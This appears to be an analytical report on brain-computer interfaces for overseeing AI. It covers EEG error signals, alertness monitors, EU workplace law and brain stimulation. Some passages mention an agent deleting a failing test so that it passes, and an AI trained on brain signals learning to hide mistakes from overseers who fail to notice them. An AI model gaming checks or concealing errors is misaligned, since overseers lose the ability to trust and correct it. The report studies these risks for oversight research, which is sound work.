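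This improvement may not have needed brain data. The network may have learned only that a car close ahead is dangerous, a rule that could have been programmed into the AI directly. None of the comparison systems used the same network trained to recognise danger without EEG. The method is also limited as oversight because the AI learns from a fixed model of how 20 people reacted to braking cars, which can't flag a kind of danger that none of them encountered.

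When software controlled the accelerator and brake and participants only steered, their brain responses to the braking car were substantially weaker than when they had to brake themselves. This is the most useful result for oversight, because an overseer of an autonomous system is in much the same position for most of the working day. Experiments on people who are in control therefore probably overestimate the signal an overseer would produce.

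### Wrong goal or wrong method

An ErrP reveals that something seems wrong, but not what. In September 2026 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) announced Neural Value Alignment, a method that tries to provide some of the missing information. Sang Wan Lee's group at KAIST developed it with Microsoft Research Asia. Their paper had appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August.

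The method distinguishes two brain responses to an AI's behaviour. A reward prediction error occurs when the AI has misunderstood the person's goal, and a state prediction error occurs when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in an unexpected way. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* gives the example of someone who wants water and asks a household robot for a drink. If the robot brings coffee, the person has a reward prediction error. If it walks to the kitchen for tap water when there is a bottle beside the person, they have a state prediction error.

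The researchers recorded EEG from people as they watched an AI perform tasks, sometimes using the wrong method, pursuing the wrong goal, or both. The two kinds of error produced different EEG patterns, a third pattern appeared when they occurred together, and a decoder learned to tell the patterns apart. In the full system, a wrong-method signal makes the AI look for another way to reach the same goal, while a wrong-goal signal makes it reconsider what the person wants.

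Only the recording and decoding used real brain signals. KAIST used simulations to test how well the AI adapted, and it adjusted faster than other approaches when the person's goal suddenly changed or some of the feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a real person's reactions would lead the AI to the right correction. New Atlas points out that the researchers haven't demonstrated the method with a robot operating freely around a person.

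Distinguishing errors about the goal from errors about the method could save an overseer much explanation, if it works. But which kind of error the AI has made can depend on how one describes the task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. One could say that it reached the goal by a bad method, or that it pursued the wrong goal, because the programmer wanted a working program. It isn't clear which response the programmer's brain would produce, or whether another programmer's brain would produce the same one.

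The EEG response to a bad outcome is also hard to separate from the response to any surprise. In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) recorded people playing a timing game in which outcomes varied in how good, how large and how likely they were. When they analysed wins and losses separately, they found that a signal which had seemed to track whether an outcome was better or worse than expected combined two overlapping responses, each of which tracked only the size of the surprise. A decoder may still be able to distinguish the two, because one follows losses and the other follows wins. But this result is a good reason to check that a "disapproval" decoder doesn't respond when an AI does something unexpectedly clever.

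### Why most alarms would be false

Most of an AI's actions are acceptable, so even a fairly accurate decoder used to stop it can raise mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, a decoder with 80% accuracy passed on 8 real objections and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms were real. The example assumes that the overseer notices every wrong action and that the decoder has 80% sensitivity (the share of the overseer's error responses it detects) and 80% specificity (the share of acceptable actions for which it raises no alarm). The 80% figures are reasonable given the 70–90% accuracy of the robot-arm decoders.

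Each judgement carries the entropy of the alarm minus the entropy that remains once we know whether the action was wrong. With H(x) as the entropy of an event with probability x, this is

H(0.206) − H(0.2) ≈ 0.734 − 0.722 ≈ 0.012 bit

At that rate, the overseer would have to watch more than 80 actions to convey a single bit.

A system that paused the AI at every alarm would interrupt it about once every five actions. At ten seconds per alarm, the overseer would spend about 34 minutes checking the alarms from 1,000 actions and would find 8 faults. For half of the alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 99.2%.

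Faults may be easier to detect when they are rare, because unexpected events usually provoke larger brain responses. But people pay less attention when nothing happens for a long time. No experiment described here shows which effect would be stronger when only one action in a hundred is wrong.

### Several observers

If a decoder's mistakes come mostly from noise in each person's EEG, combining decoders from several people should help. Suppose five people watch the same actions, each with their own decoder, and the system raises an alarm only when enough of the decoders agree. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 actions, 10 of them faulty. The middle columns assume that everyone notices every fault and that the decoders err independently. The last two columns assume that half the faults look fine to everyone, so the decoders flag them no more often than they flag acceptable actions.

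| Decoders needed for an alarm | False alarms | Faults caught, all noticed | Share of alarms that are real | Faults caught, half unnoticed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one observer) | 198 | 8.0 | 4% | 5.0 | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 57 | 9.4 | 14% | 5.0 | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 53% | 3.7 | 36% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 91% | 1.6 | 84% |

When everyone notices the faults, requiring four of the five decoders to agree removes almost all the false alarms and still catches about three-quarters of the faults. The drawback is that five people have to watch everything, but that might be acceptable for a few very important decisions.

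If people notice only five of ten faults, averaging the recordings of a hundred observers could let the system catch nearly all of those five, with hardly any false alarms. It would still miss the other five, because averaging removes noise but can't create a response that none of the brains produced. People with similar training who look at the same screen will probably miss many of the same faults, so observers with different expertise or access to different information would be more useful than additional observers of the same kind.

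If an acceptable action startles all five people, all five decoders may flag it as an error. The table's assumption that false alarms are independent would then fail too.

### Zander's claim and the errors nobody notices

Thorsten Zander, who coined the term "passive BCI", makes the strongest claim for these methods. In a podcast for Existential Hope, *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, he called his work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". Zander co-founded Zander Labs, which develops passive BCIs, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He argues that developers now train AI on occasional human ratings, while a brain could supply feedback continuously and without effort.

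Zander is right that this would produce many more judgements per hour. These judgements could eventually cover more than errors. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes also using the brain's responses to value and confidence, some of which are automatic too, but reports that few researchers have tried this.

But no error response occurs when a person doesn't notice the error. Someone who overlooks a security flaw in an agent's code will react as calmly as if the code were good. Overseers often miss the mistakes that matter most in advanced AI, because the system knows more than they do, works faster than they can follow, or conceals what it is doing. A passive BCI can detect judgements that a person hasn't reported, but only if the person has made them.

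An ErrP also depends on what people expect, which isn't the same as what they approve of. An overseer who has watched an agent ignore a minor rule every day for a month may no longer be surprised by it, even though they would still object if asked.

Training on these signals could make the problem worse. With a reward of 1 − p, a mistake that the person overlooks gets the same reward as a correct action, and a higher one than a correct action that surprises them. This gives the AI an incentive to avoid alarming people, including by hiding its mistakes. Ordinary ratings have the same weakness, but a rater can spend an hour running the AI's code before scoring it, whereas an ErrP reflects only what the person understood in the first half-second.

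Zander worries that social networks could exploit people's unconscious brain reactions to manipulate them, and he doubts that regulation alone would prevent this. The same concern applies to an AI that receives a continuous record of what its overseer does and doesn't notice.

The robot, game and driving experiments all involve visible movement, so researchers know roughly when the person saw the mistake and can examine the EEG just after that moment. Overseers of software agents mostly read text and code. They may realise that something is wrong 20 seconds after reading the relevant line, or only after comparing it with another file. A decoder would have to search the whole recording for a brief response at an unknown time, which creates many more opportunities for false alarms. Eye tracking could narrow down when the person read each line, but not when they understood it.

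### Compared with a button or a written rating

An overseer who knows that an action is wrong can press a button. Suppose they press it for 8 of the 10 faults in 1,000 actions and once by mistake. Eight of the nine alarms are then real, and each judgement provides about 0.056 bits of information, nearly five times as much as one from the ErrP decoder with the same sensitivity. The single mistaken press is an assumption, but even with 50 mistaken presses, the button would produce about a quarter as many false alarms as the decoder.

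The ErrP appears within half a second, but the robot-arm decoders used two-second segments, which reduces its speed advantage over a button. A person who is ready to act can often press one in under two seconds.

Only the driving experiment compared its brain-based reward with explicit human ratings. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips, and Zhuang and colleagues trained a reward model on their choices. The AI that learned from these ratings scored 66 in the braking task, compared with 79 for the AI that learned from predicted brain responses. In the left-turn task, the scores were 49 and 57. But the researchers trained only five AIs with each method, and the scores varied so much that differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

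The EEG for the braking task took about four hours to record, from two six-minute drives by each of 20 people, while the ratings took about ten hours of work. But the four hours don't include the time needed to fit 64 electrodes to each person's head, or the time of the 12 people whose data the researchers couldn't use.

Neural Value Alignment distinguishes four states (no error, wrong goal, wrong method, or both), so each reading carries at most two bits, even with a perfect decoder. An overseer could give the same answer with two buttons. A written comment can carry far more information. For example, "restore the test and fix the function" specifies what the agent should do next.

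ErrPs would be most useful when people can't easily give explicit feedback because they are paralyzed, have their hands full, or would have to judge so many quick actions that pressing a button for each would exhaust them. ErrPs might also reveal a mistake that an overseer briefly notices and then dismisses, and the system could then prompt them to look again.

That last use would add the most to oversight, and researchers could test it fairly easily. They could give people both a button and an EEG cap, plant rare faults in an agent's work, and count the faults that the decoder detects but people don't report with the button. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* offers a suitable measure called "system gain", which is how much the EEG improves each prediction that the system could already make without it. If the overseer can use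 their hands, the system without EEG should include the button.

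## Studies that monitor the attention of people who supervise machines

An overseer whose mind has wandered won't notice an AI's mistake, so there will be no ErrP for a decoder to find. A passive BCI could instead monitor the overseer's state. If the recording suggested they were drowsy, overloaded or no longer paying attention, software could warn them, slow the AI down or call a colleague. These states are easier to decode than an ErrP because they last for minutes, so the decoder can average over that time.

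### Loss of vigilance and over-trust

Psychologists have studied loss of vigilance since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tried to explain why radar operators missed more targets late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the rare double steps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

People can also miss a machine's errors because they trust it too much. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the software missed. They caught about 82% of these faults when the software's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of the faults.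 An overseer who does other work while a dependable AI runs in the background is therefore at particular risk of missing its errors.

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

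EEG seems much better suited to detecting loss of vigilance than over-trust. A radiologist who accepts a machine's wrong suggestion may be wide awake and working at a comfortable pace, so a recording of their alertness would look normal.

### EEG that simplifies an air traffic controller's screen

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested whether software could use EEG to detect when a person needs help. Twelve students near the end of a three-year air traffic control course in Toulouse each handled three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic. A classifier learned to distinguish the two using slow "theta" waves over the front of the head, which tend to strengthen as a task gets harder, and "alpha" waves further back, which tend to weaken.

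The classifier then estimated the student's workload continuously, averaging over 30 seconds so that the display would not keep switching. When the estimate passed a personal threshold, the software simplified the radar screen. It hid aircraft that would not cross the student's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking, and made collision warnings more noticeable. Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with these aids available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five.

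The aids came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended. Students also operated the controls faster when the aids were available, after adjustment for the number of aircraft they handled. If the aids had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045). The students' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues cite them as confirmation.

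Performance improved, but it isn't clear that the EEG was responsible. The experiment compared aids that the EEG switched on with no aids. A less cluttered screen might help anyone in heavy traffic, and software could have switched the aids on by counting aircraft. A better comparison would give everyone the same aids and vary only whether EEG, the amount of traffic, or a button triggers them. The researchers also measured how quickly students used the controls, not whether they overlooked a dangerous situation, which matters most in oversight.

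The workload estimate was only moderately accurate. In the calibration recordings, not the test scenarios, the classifier distinguished light from heavy traffic 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even that figure may be too high. The classifier used two-second samples that began an eighth of a second apart, so neighbouring samples shared about 94% of their data. If neighbours were split between the training and test sets, the classifier was partly tested on data it had been trained on. The classifier is patented, and the research team included people from BrainSigns, a university spin-off company, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

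The aids were also limited to addressing overload. People who supervise an AI may sometimes be overwhelmed, but for much of the day they are more likely to have too little to do. Hiding information would not relieve their boredom and might make it worse. The remedy is to give them some of the work back. Laboratory experiments that Aricò and colleagues cite did something like this by using EEG to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual control. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) combined EEG with eye tracking to keep controllers involved when automation does most of the work, a situation much closer to that of someone who oversees AI.

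In their 2026 driving experiment, Zhuang and colleagues found weaker brain responses when software controlled the pedals. They didn't use the weaker responses as a signal to hand control back to the driver, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would make driving safer.

### How much an attention monitor could add

Suppose an overseer is inattentive for 20% of a shift. They catch 80% of an AI's faults while attentive and 30% while inattentive, so overall they catch

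0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

Now suppose that an EEG monitor recognises both states 75% of the time, and that a fresh colleague, who also catches 80% of faults, takes over whenever the monitor detects inattention. The colleague would be on duty for

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%

of the shift. The overseer would now be inattentive and in charge for only 5% of it, so the pair would catch 77.5% of faults.

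But if the colleague took over for 35% of the shift at random times, the pair would catch 73.5%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from having more staff, and the EEG adds four percentage points. These inputs are illustrative, and the 75% comes from telling light traffic from heavy traffic, not from detecting inattention. The EEG would be more valuable with a better monitor or an overseer who drifts off more often. Still, any trial of such a monitor should include a group that gets more breaks without it.

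### Rapid image screening

EEG can also help an attentive person work faster. In rapid image screening, pictures appear at 2 to 10 per second while an analyst looks for a target, such as a vehicle. When a target appears, the analyst's brain produces a P3, the response to surprising events that Zhuang and colleagues measured in drivers. A decoder marks the picture that seems to have caused the P3 so that the analyst can return to it later.

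According to *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, people can detect a target in under 150 milliseconds, but when pictures appear in quick succession, the time people take to press a button varies too much to show which picture they meant. For example, if a new picture appears every 0.1 seconds and the press comes 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after the target, the press could refer to any of three or four pictures.

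In a 2006 study, Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed five people sequences of 2,500 pictures at 10 per second, and software used their EEG to sort each sequence so that likely targets came first. On average, 92% of the targets ended up among the first 250 pictures. Each sequence took just over four minutes to show. If an analyst then spent two seconds on each of the first 250 pictures, the total time would be about 12.5 minutes, compared with 83 minutes to examine all 2,500 at that pace. But the analyst would never look properly at the remaining 8% of targets.

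DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the same principle in a system for spotting threats on a battlefield. Cameras and software picked out possible threats, and a person in an EEG cap viewed short clips of them. DARPA reported in 2012 that the software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, and that adding the person reduced this to five, with the system recognising 91% of targets. These are the agency's own figures, but they are encouraging for oversight because the arrangement closely resembles one in which an automated monitor flags an AI's behaviour and a person checks the flags.

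The conditions were favourable, however. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* describes recordings from the DARPA project in which participants watched half-second clips of five pictures each. One clip in ten showed a person or a vehicle, a far higher rate than an overseer would normally face. Participants also pressed a button when they saw a target, as did the 64 people who searched street scenes in *A Benchmark Dataset for RSVP-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*. The decoder might therefore pick up some of the brain activity involved in pressing the button, although the benchmark paper cites earlier work that found similar performance without button presses.

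Showing pictures quickly also makes people miss targets. For roughly half a second after noticing one target, people often fail to notice another, an effect called the attentional blink. At 10 pictures per second, the next target could easily appear within that time. Showing the pictures again in a different order would help, but it would double the viewing time.

Rapid screening suits pictures because a person can recognise an object at a glance and the software records exactly when each picture appeared. *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm* lists typical targets as text, numbers, people, vehicles and aircraft, which an analyst can look for. Code and plans have neither advantage. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word plan takes 75 seconds to read, long enough to show 750 pictures. As with ErrPs, the software would have no record of when the overseer spotted a problem, and the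 overseer often doesn't know what kind of problem to look for.

There may still be a niche in AI oversight. Some agents operate a computer through its ordinary screen, and a reviewer could flick through their screenshots for visible problems, such as a payment page that the agent had no reason to open. But an image classifier could do much of this too. *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* justifies the use of people partly by the weak generalisation of computer vision at the time, a justification that has presumably weakened since. The better reason to use a person would be that nobody trusts the classifier to judge another AI.

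### Brain monitoring at work

SmartCap already sells the simplest form of brain monitoring, an EEG headband called Lifeband that detects microsleeps, in which a tired person nods off for a few seconds. According to Welcome to the Jungle's *How neurotech could boost your performance at work*, transport and manufacturing companies welcomed it. Sosa Navarro (2026), in *Workplace Neurosurveillance*, mentions the headband's use as safety equipment and EEG monitoring of tired lorry drivers. Drowsiness is a sensible target because it shows up fairly clearly on EEG and obviously affects driving.

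To show that EEG headbands prevent accidents, a study would have to compare workers who wear them with similar workers who don't. A company's decision to buy them doesn't show this. Some of the best comparative evidence comes from cameras. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported in 2017 that when a camera system detected fatigue in commercial drivers and sounded an alarm in the cab, fatigue events fell by 66% compared with a period without alarms. They fell by about 95% when the system also immediately alerted the driver's company. The same cameras counted the events, and one of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, so this isn't independent proof of fewer crashes. But it is a strong result for a device that nobody has to wear, and EEG headbands would need to improve on it.

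Monitoring concentration is a more ambitious goal. Emotiv's MN8 earbuds record brain activity and alert workers and their managers when concentration dips. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the US Air Force has a $1.2 million project with the start-up Neurable to study whether headphones with EEG sensors can track cognitive fitness. The study will compare brain activity with performance on tasks such as memory tests, with and without sleep deprivation, according to the Marine Corps Times version of the article. Neurable expects to finish development within about two years.

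Neurable claims that an earlier study with the Air Force's laboratory validated its focus score. The score dropped when participants were interrupted, and people with higher scores gave correct answers faster. This is the company's own account of a laboratory task. If correct, it shows that the score tracks attention, but not that people work better when they know their score. Neurable also reports that people took 20 to 30 seconds to regain their focus after a distraction. An alert about poor concentration is also a distraction, so frequent false alerts could do more harm than good.

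### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

EU law may limit which of these monitors an employer can use. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Sosa Navarro. The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. These guidelines are not binding, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

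The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, which in the Commission's view includes EEG. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a headband that detects drowsiness falls outside the ban. The safety exception applies only to the protection of life and health, and the Commission wants employers to check whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose.

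The table applies the guidelines to what a headset might detect in an overseer. The guidelines don't discuss people who oversee AI, so some of these answers are uncertain.

| What the headset detects | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Drowsiness or fatigue | Outside the ban |
| Boredom or anxiety | Inside the ban, unless a lapse would pose a specific danger, as with dangerous machines or chemicals |
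| Surprise or disgust at an AI's action | Probably inside the ban, since the Act names both as emotions |
| Mental workload | Unclear |
| A deliberate command | Probably outside, though the Commission's inclusion of "intentions" leaves some doubt |

Monitoring attention is probably harder to justify than monitoring fatigue. The Commission's examples of banned uses include a school that uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. An employer who wanted to detect boredom in someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles could cite the danger to life. The case would be much weaker if that person were watching an agent edit a customer database, because the ban's exception doesn't cover protecting property.

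The entry on surprise matters most for the experiments with ErrPs. A developer could argue that an ErrP is a sign that the brain has detected an error, not an emotion. That might be right, but a system that uses ErrPs to estimate how strongly an overseer disapproves would be harder to defend. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out a similar difficulty with fatigue, which can look like an emotion from the outside. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. An EEG headset sold to detect tiredness could raise that question.

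The Commission also treats the ban as covering both emotions and intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban itself mentions only emotions. If the Commission's reading is taken very literally, a BCI that decodes an overseer's intention to stop an agent might be illegal at work. The ban is surely not meant to prevent this use, but a company would want the question settled before buying the equipment.

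A system that lawfully infers emotions under the safety exception still counts as high-risk AI, so Article 14 will require human oversight of it, even when it is used to monitor a human overseer.

Sosa Navarro's main worry is that the ban doesn't cover fatigue, which does not count as an emotion in any setting. An employer could therefore collect fatigue data even where tiredness endangers nobody, and then use it in decisions about staff. An overseer might reasonably fear that data from a monitor meant to catch lapses would be used in their performance review. The Commission forbids that kind of reuse for systems that rely on the safety exception. Fatigue monitors are not governed by that exception, but data protection law still applies to them.

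### Advice on neural data

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on neurotechnology and AI on 8 September 2026. The statement focuses on the whole chain of devices, data stores, models and companies that collect and reuse brain data. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group thinks rules about individuals' data are too narrow for systems that can infer mental states and adapt to them.

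*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) summarises the group's recommendations, which include stronger protection for brain data and anything inferred from it, and protection against disproportionate control when such inferences have serious consequences for people. Both would matter to overseers. A company that records overseers to check their alertness would also acquire data for training AI to imitate or predict them, and they might agree to the alertness checks but not to the training.

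UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile their staff, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It doesn't bind companies directly, but it can shape national laws and voluntary schemes. For example, the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a planned seal of approval that follows the recommendation.

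Miguel Ángel Elizalde, a law researcher, argues in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026) that courts could protect people without new rights for brain data, by interpreting existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought with neurotechnology in mind.

### Whether an overseer can freely consent

An overseer may agree to wear a headset because they could lose their job if they refuse. OnLabor's *Neuro Surveillance and the Right to Be Humans at Work* makes this point about workplace surveillance generally, and notes that European countries have responded by involving unions and works councils. According to Sosa Navarro, the European Court of Human Rights found in a case about video monitoring in Montenegro that tacit consent did not make the surveillance less intrusive.

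Brain data creates a further problem because people don't know what it reveals about them. The Council of Europe warns in its draft guidelines that neural data often reflects subconscious activity, which makes informed consent harder. An overseer might agree to a check for drowsiness without realising that the same recording can reveal epilepsy or mild cognitive impairment. These risks are greater when the employer keeps the recordings. A headset that estimated drowsiness on the spot, warned only the wearer and deleted the signal would be much easier to accept.

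Data protection authorities in the Berlin Group, an international working group, want neurotechnology to be voluntary, with explicit consent that people can withdraw at any time, according to heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies*. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, similarly says soldiers should be able to opt out without penalty. He was not speaking for the government.

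A safety system that depends on the headset is hard to reconcile with this. If overseers can take the headset off whenever they like, the oversight has to be good enough without it. If wearing it is a condition of the job, their consent means little, and the employer needs some other justification. Airline pilots accept intrusive medical checks as a condition of their job because they are responsible for passengers' lives. A similar argument might work for a few people who oversee very dangerous systems, but not for most office workers who review what an agent has written.

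Employers also have a less intrusive way to find out whether overseers are paying attention. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and record how many they spot. A company could similarly plant harmless faults in an AI's work. This would directly measure how often the overseer misses mistakes, including through over-trust, and it requires no brain data. But it reveals a lapse only after the overseer has missed something, whereas EEG might give a warning beforehand. That earlier warning would be a brain monitor's main advantage, and planted faults would be a good way to test whether the monitor provides it.

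## Experiments that send signals into the brain from outside

An overseer normally learns what an AI is doing from a screen or a loudspeaker. A BCI that sends signals into the brain could in principle deliver the same information directly, or keep the overseer alert enough to act on it. In experiments so far, magnetic pulses sent through the skull have conveyed at best about one yes or no every seven seconds, whereas a person can read the word "yes" in a quarter of a second.

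### How stimulation acts on neurons

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head. A brief, strong current in the coil creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain tissue beneath, which can make neurons fire. A single pulse over the area that controls the hand makes the hand jerk. A pulse over the visual area at the back of the head can make the person see a flash of light, called a phosphene.

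Electrical stimulation through the scalp is much weaker. In its most common form, transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a battery drives one or two milliamps between electrodes on the head for 20 or 30 minutes. Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues estimated in 2018, partly from measurements on cadavers, that about three-quarters of the current never reaches the brain. The rest shifts a neuron's voltage by a fraction of a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a rise of roughly 15 millivolts to fire. So tDCS can't make neurons fire on command, but it may make them slightly more or less responsive to other inputs.

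Focused ultrasound pushes on the tissue. It probably opens pressure-sensitive channels in neurons' membranes, but researchers haven't settled how it works. In *An amazing discovery*, Luca Turin says this is why he has always been wary of the method.

To deliver a message, a device must produce a sensation that the person can tell apart from others, at a moment the sender chooses. Shifting a general state such as alertness doesn't require the person to interpret anything, and the effect can build up over minutes, but it should last. TMS can do either, depending on the pulse rate, while tDCS is suited only to shifting a state.

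### Messages from one brain to another

Most of the evidence on delivering messages comes from brain-to-brain interfaces, which decode one person's EEG and stimulate another person's brain. An AI could take the sender's place, so the receiving half is the part relevant to oversight.

Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, tested three pairs of people at the University of Washington. In each pair, the sender watched a computer game and had to fire a cannon at rockets but spare supply planes. To fire, the sender imagined moving their right hand. The receiver sat in another building, facing a blank wall and listening to music or an audiobook, with their right hand on a touchpad. The imagined movement triggered a magnetic pulse to the receiver's brain, which jerked the receiver's hand upwards. The hand pressed the pad as it fell back.

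The three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets, and mistakenly shot down 38%, 19% and 0% of the planes. Since half the targets were rockets, they made the right decision about 73%, 53% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers turned the coil over so the pulse couldn't move the hand, no receiver pressed the pad. The second pair did badly because the sender couldn't control the EEG cursor. All three receivers responded to nearly every pulse, so in this experiment writing to the brain was more reliable than reading from it.

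For safety, Rao and colleagues left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which gives a maximum rate of

1 bit ÷ 20 s = 0.05 bits/s

The receivers in this experiment learned nothing about the game, because the pulse moved their hands without telling them anything. Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent something closer to a message. A sender in India transmitted the words "hola" and "ciao" to receivers in France, who saw a flash for a 1 and no flash for a 0. Each word took 20 bits, and the researchers sent each word seven times so that a majority vote could correct the errors. At 2 bits a minute, a four-letter word took

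140 bits ÷ 2 bits/min = 70 minutes

A reader takes in a word of that length in a single glance, about 17,000 times as fast.

Grau and colleagues took unusual care to rule out clues from sound and touch. In an early version, the coil moved to a different part of the head for a 0, and they realised the receiver might feel or hear it move. They then had a robot rotate the coil on the same spot and gave the receivers earplugs and an eye mask. In control tests with no flashes, two receivers could not reliably tell the coil's orientations apart.

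*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected three people at a time. Five groups played a simplified version of Tetris. Two Senders could see whether a falling block needed rotating, but the Receiver, who made the decision, couldn't see the gap the block had to fill. Each Sender answered by looking at one of two flickering lights. The Receiver then got one magnetic pulse to the brain for each Sender, strong enough to cause a flash for "yes" and too weak for "no", and chose whether to rotate the block using the same kind of lights. A second round let the group correct a mistake. On average, the groups got 81% of the blocks right, compared with 50% by chance. The pulses were eight seconds apart, so the Receiver could get at most 0.125 bits per second from them.

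The table compares these limits with the limit from a later experiment that used flashes as directions, and with the rate of reading. The stimulation rates assume that every signal gets through correctly.

| Method | What the person perceives | Shortest time per bit | Maximum rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grau and colleagues | Flash or no flash | 30 s | 0.03 |
| Rao and colleagues | A jerk of the hand | 20 s | 0.05 |
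| Jiang and colleagues | Flash or no flash | 8 s | 0.125 |
| Gebrehiwot and colleagues | Flash on the left or right | 7 s | 0.14 |
| Reading "yes" or "no" on a screen | A word | 0.25 s | 4 |

The last row overstates how well stimulation compares with reading, because a word on a screen can be any of thousands. Reading ordinary English conveys at least 19 bits per second, about 150 times the BrainNet limit.

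The long gaps between pulses are a safety precaution. Magnetic pulses can be delivered faster, and doctors treat depression with ten per second. But pulses at such rates can change how excitable brain tissue is, and the change can outlast the pulses. A fast magnetic link might therefore alter an overseer's brain as well as send it information.

### Attempts at a faster channel

Gebrehiwot, Kato and Nakazawa (2021), in *Inducing lateralized phosphenes over the occipital lobe using transcranial magnetic stimulation*, placed a coil over each side of the visual area to make people see flashes on the left or right, which they used to decide which way to turn in a virtual maze. Of the 15 healthy people screened, five saw no flashes and five saw them too unreliably to take part. Only one of the remaining five achieved a perfect score. A company that relied on this method might find that two-thirds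 of its candidate overseers couldn't use it.

Even a slow channel becomes more useful if the receiver chooses the questions. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, the receiver picked questions on a touchscreen to identify an object, and the sender's answers came back through magnetic stimulation. Three correct answers are enough to identify one object out of eight. An overseer could similarly ask whether an agent has opened any customer records, but could get the answer sooner by reading the agent's activity log on a screen.

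Ultrasound could shorten the wait. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans*, aimed it at the part of the brain that feels the left or right hand, so the message depended on which side they stimulated. LaRocco and Paeng (2020), in *Optimizing Computer–Brain Interface Parameters for Non-invasive Brain-to-Brain Interface*, report that earlier ultrasound links stimulated the brain for half a second. If every half-second burst conveyed one bit, the rate would be 2 bits per second.

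LaRocco and Paeng also simulated a link that reached 600 bits per minute, or 10 per second, but this figure greatly overstates how much new information such a link could carry. The simulation evaluates a one-second recording every tenth of a second and counts each one as a full bit, even though successive recordings share 90% of their data. It also assumes near-perfect accuracy.

Experiments with people have apparently not moved far beyond transmitting yes-or-no signals. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, still presents the experiments by Grau and colleagues and the BrainNet group as the milestones in non-invasive communication between people. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a system with eight commands, or up to 3 bits at a time, but the system sends them from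 a person's EEG to electrodes implanted in two mice.

*We Induced Smells With Ultrasound* (2025) describes how four engineers held an ultrasound probe against the forehead and aimed it at the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. Two of them perceived fresh air, old fruit peel, ozone and burning wood, depending on where the beam was focused. In a blind test, one team member chose the focal spot and another named the smell. The evidence is thin, since the engineers published it themselves and tested only members of their own team, using a makeshift headset.

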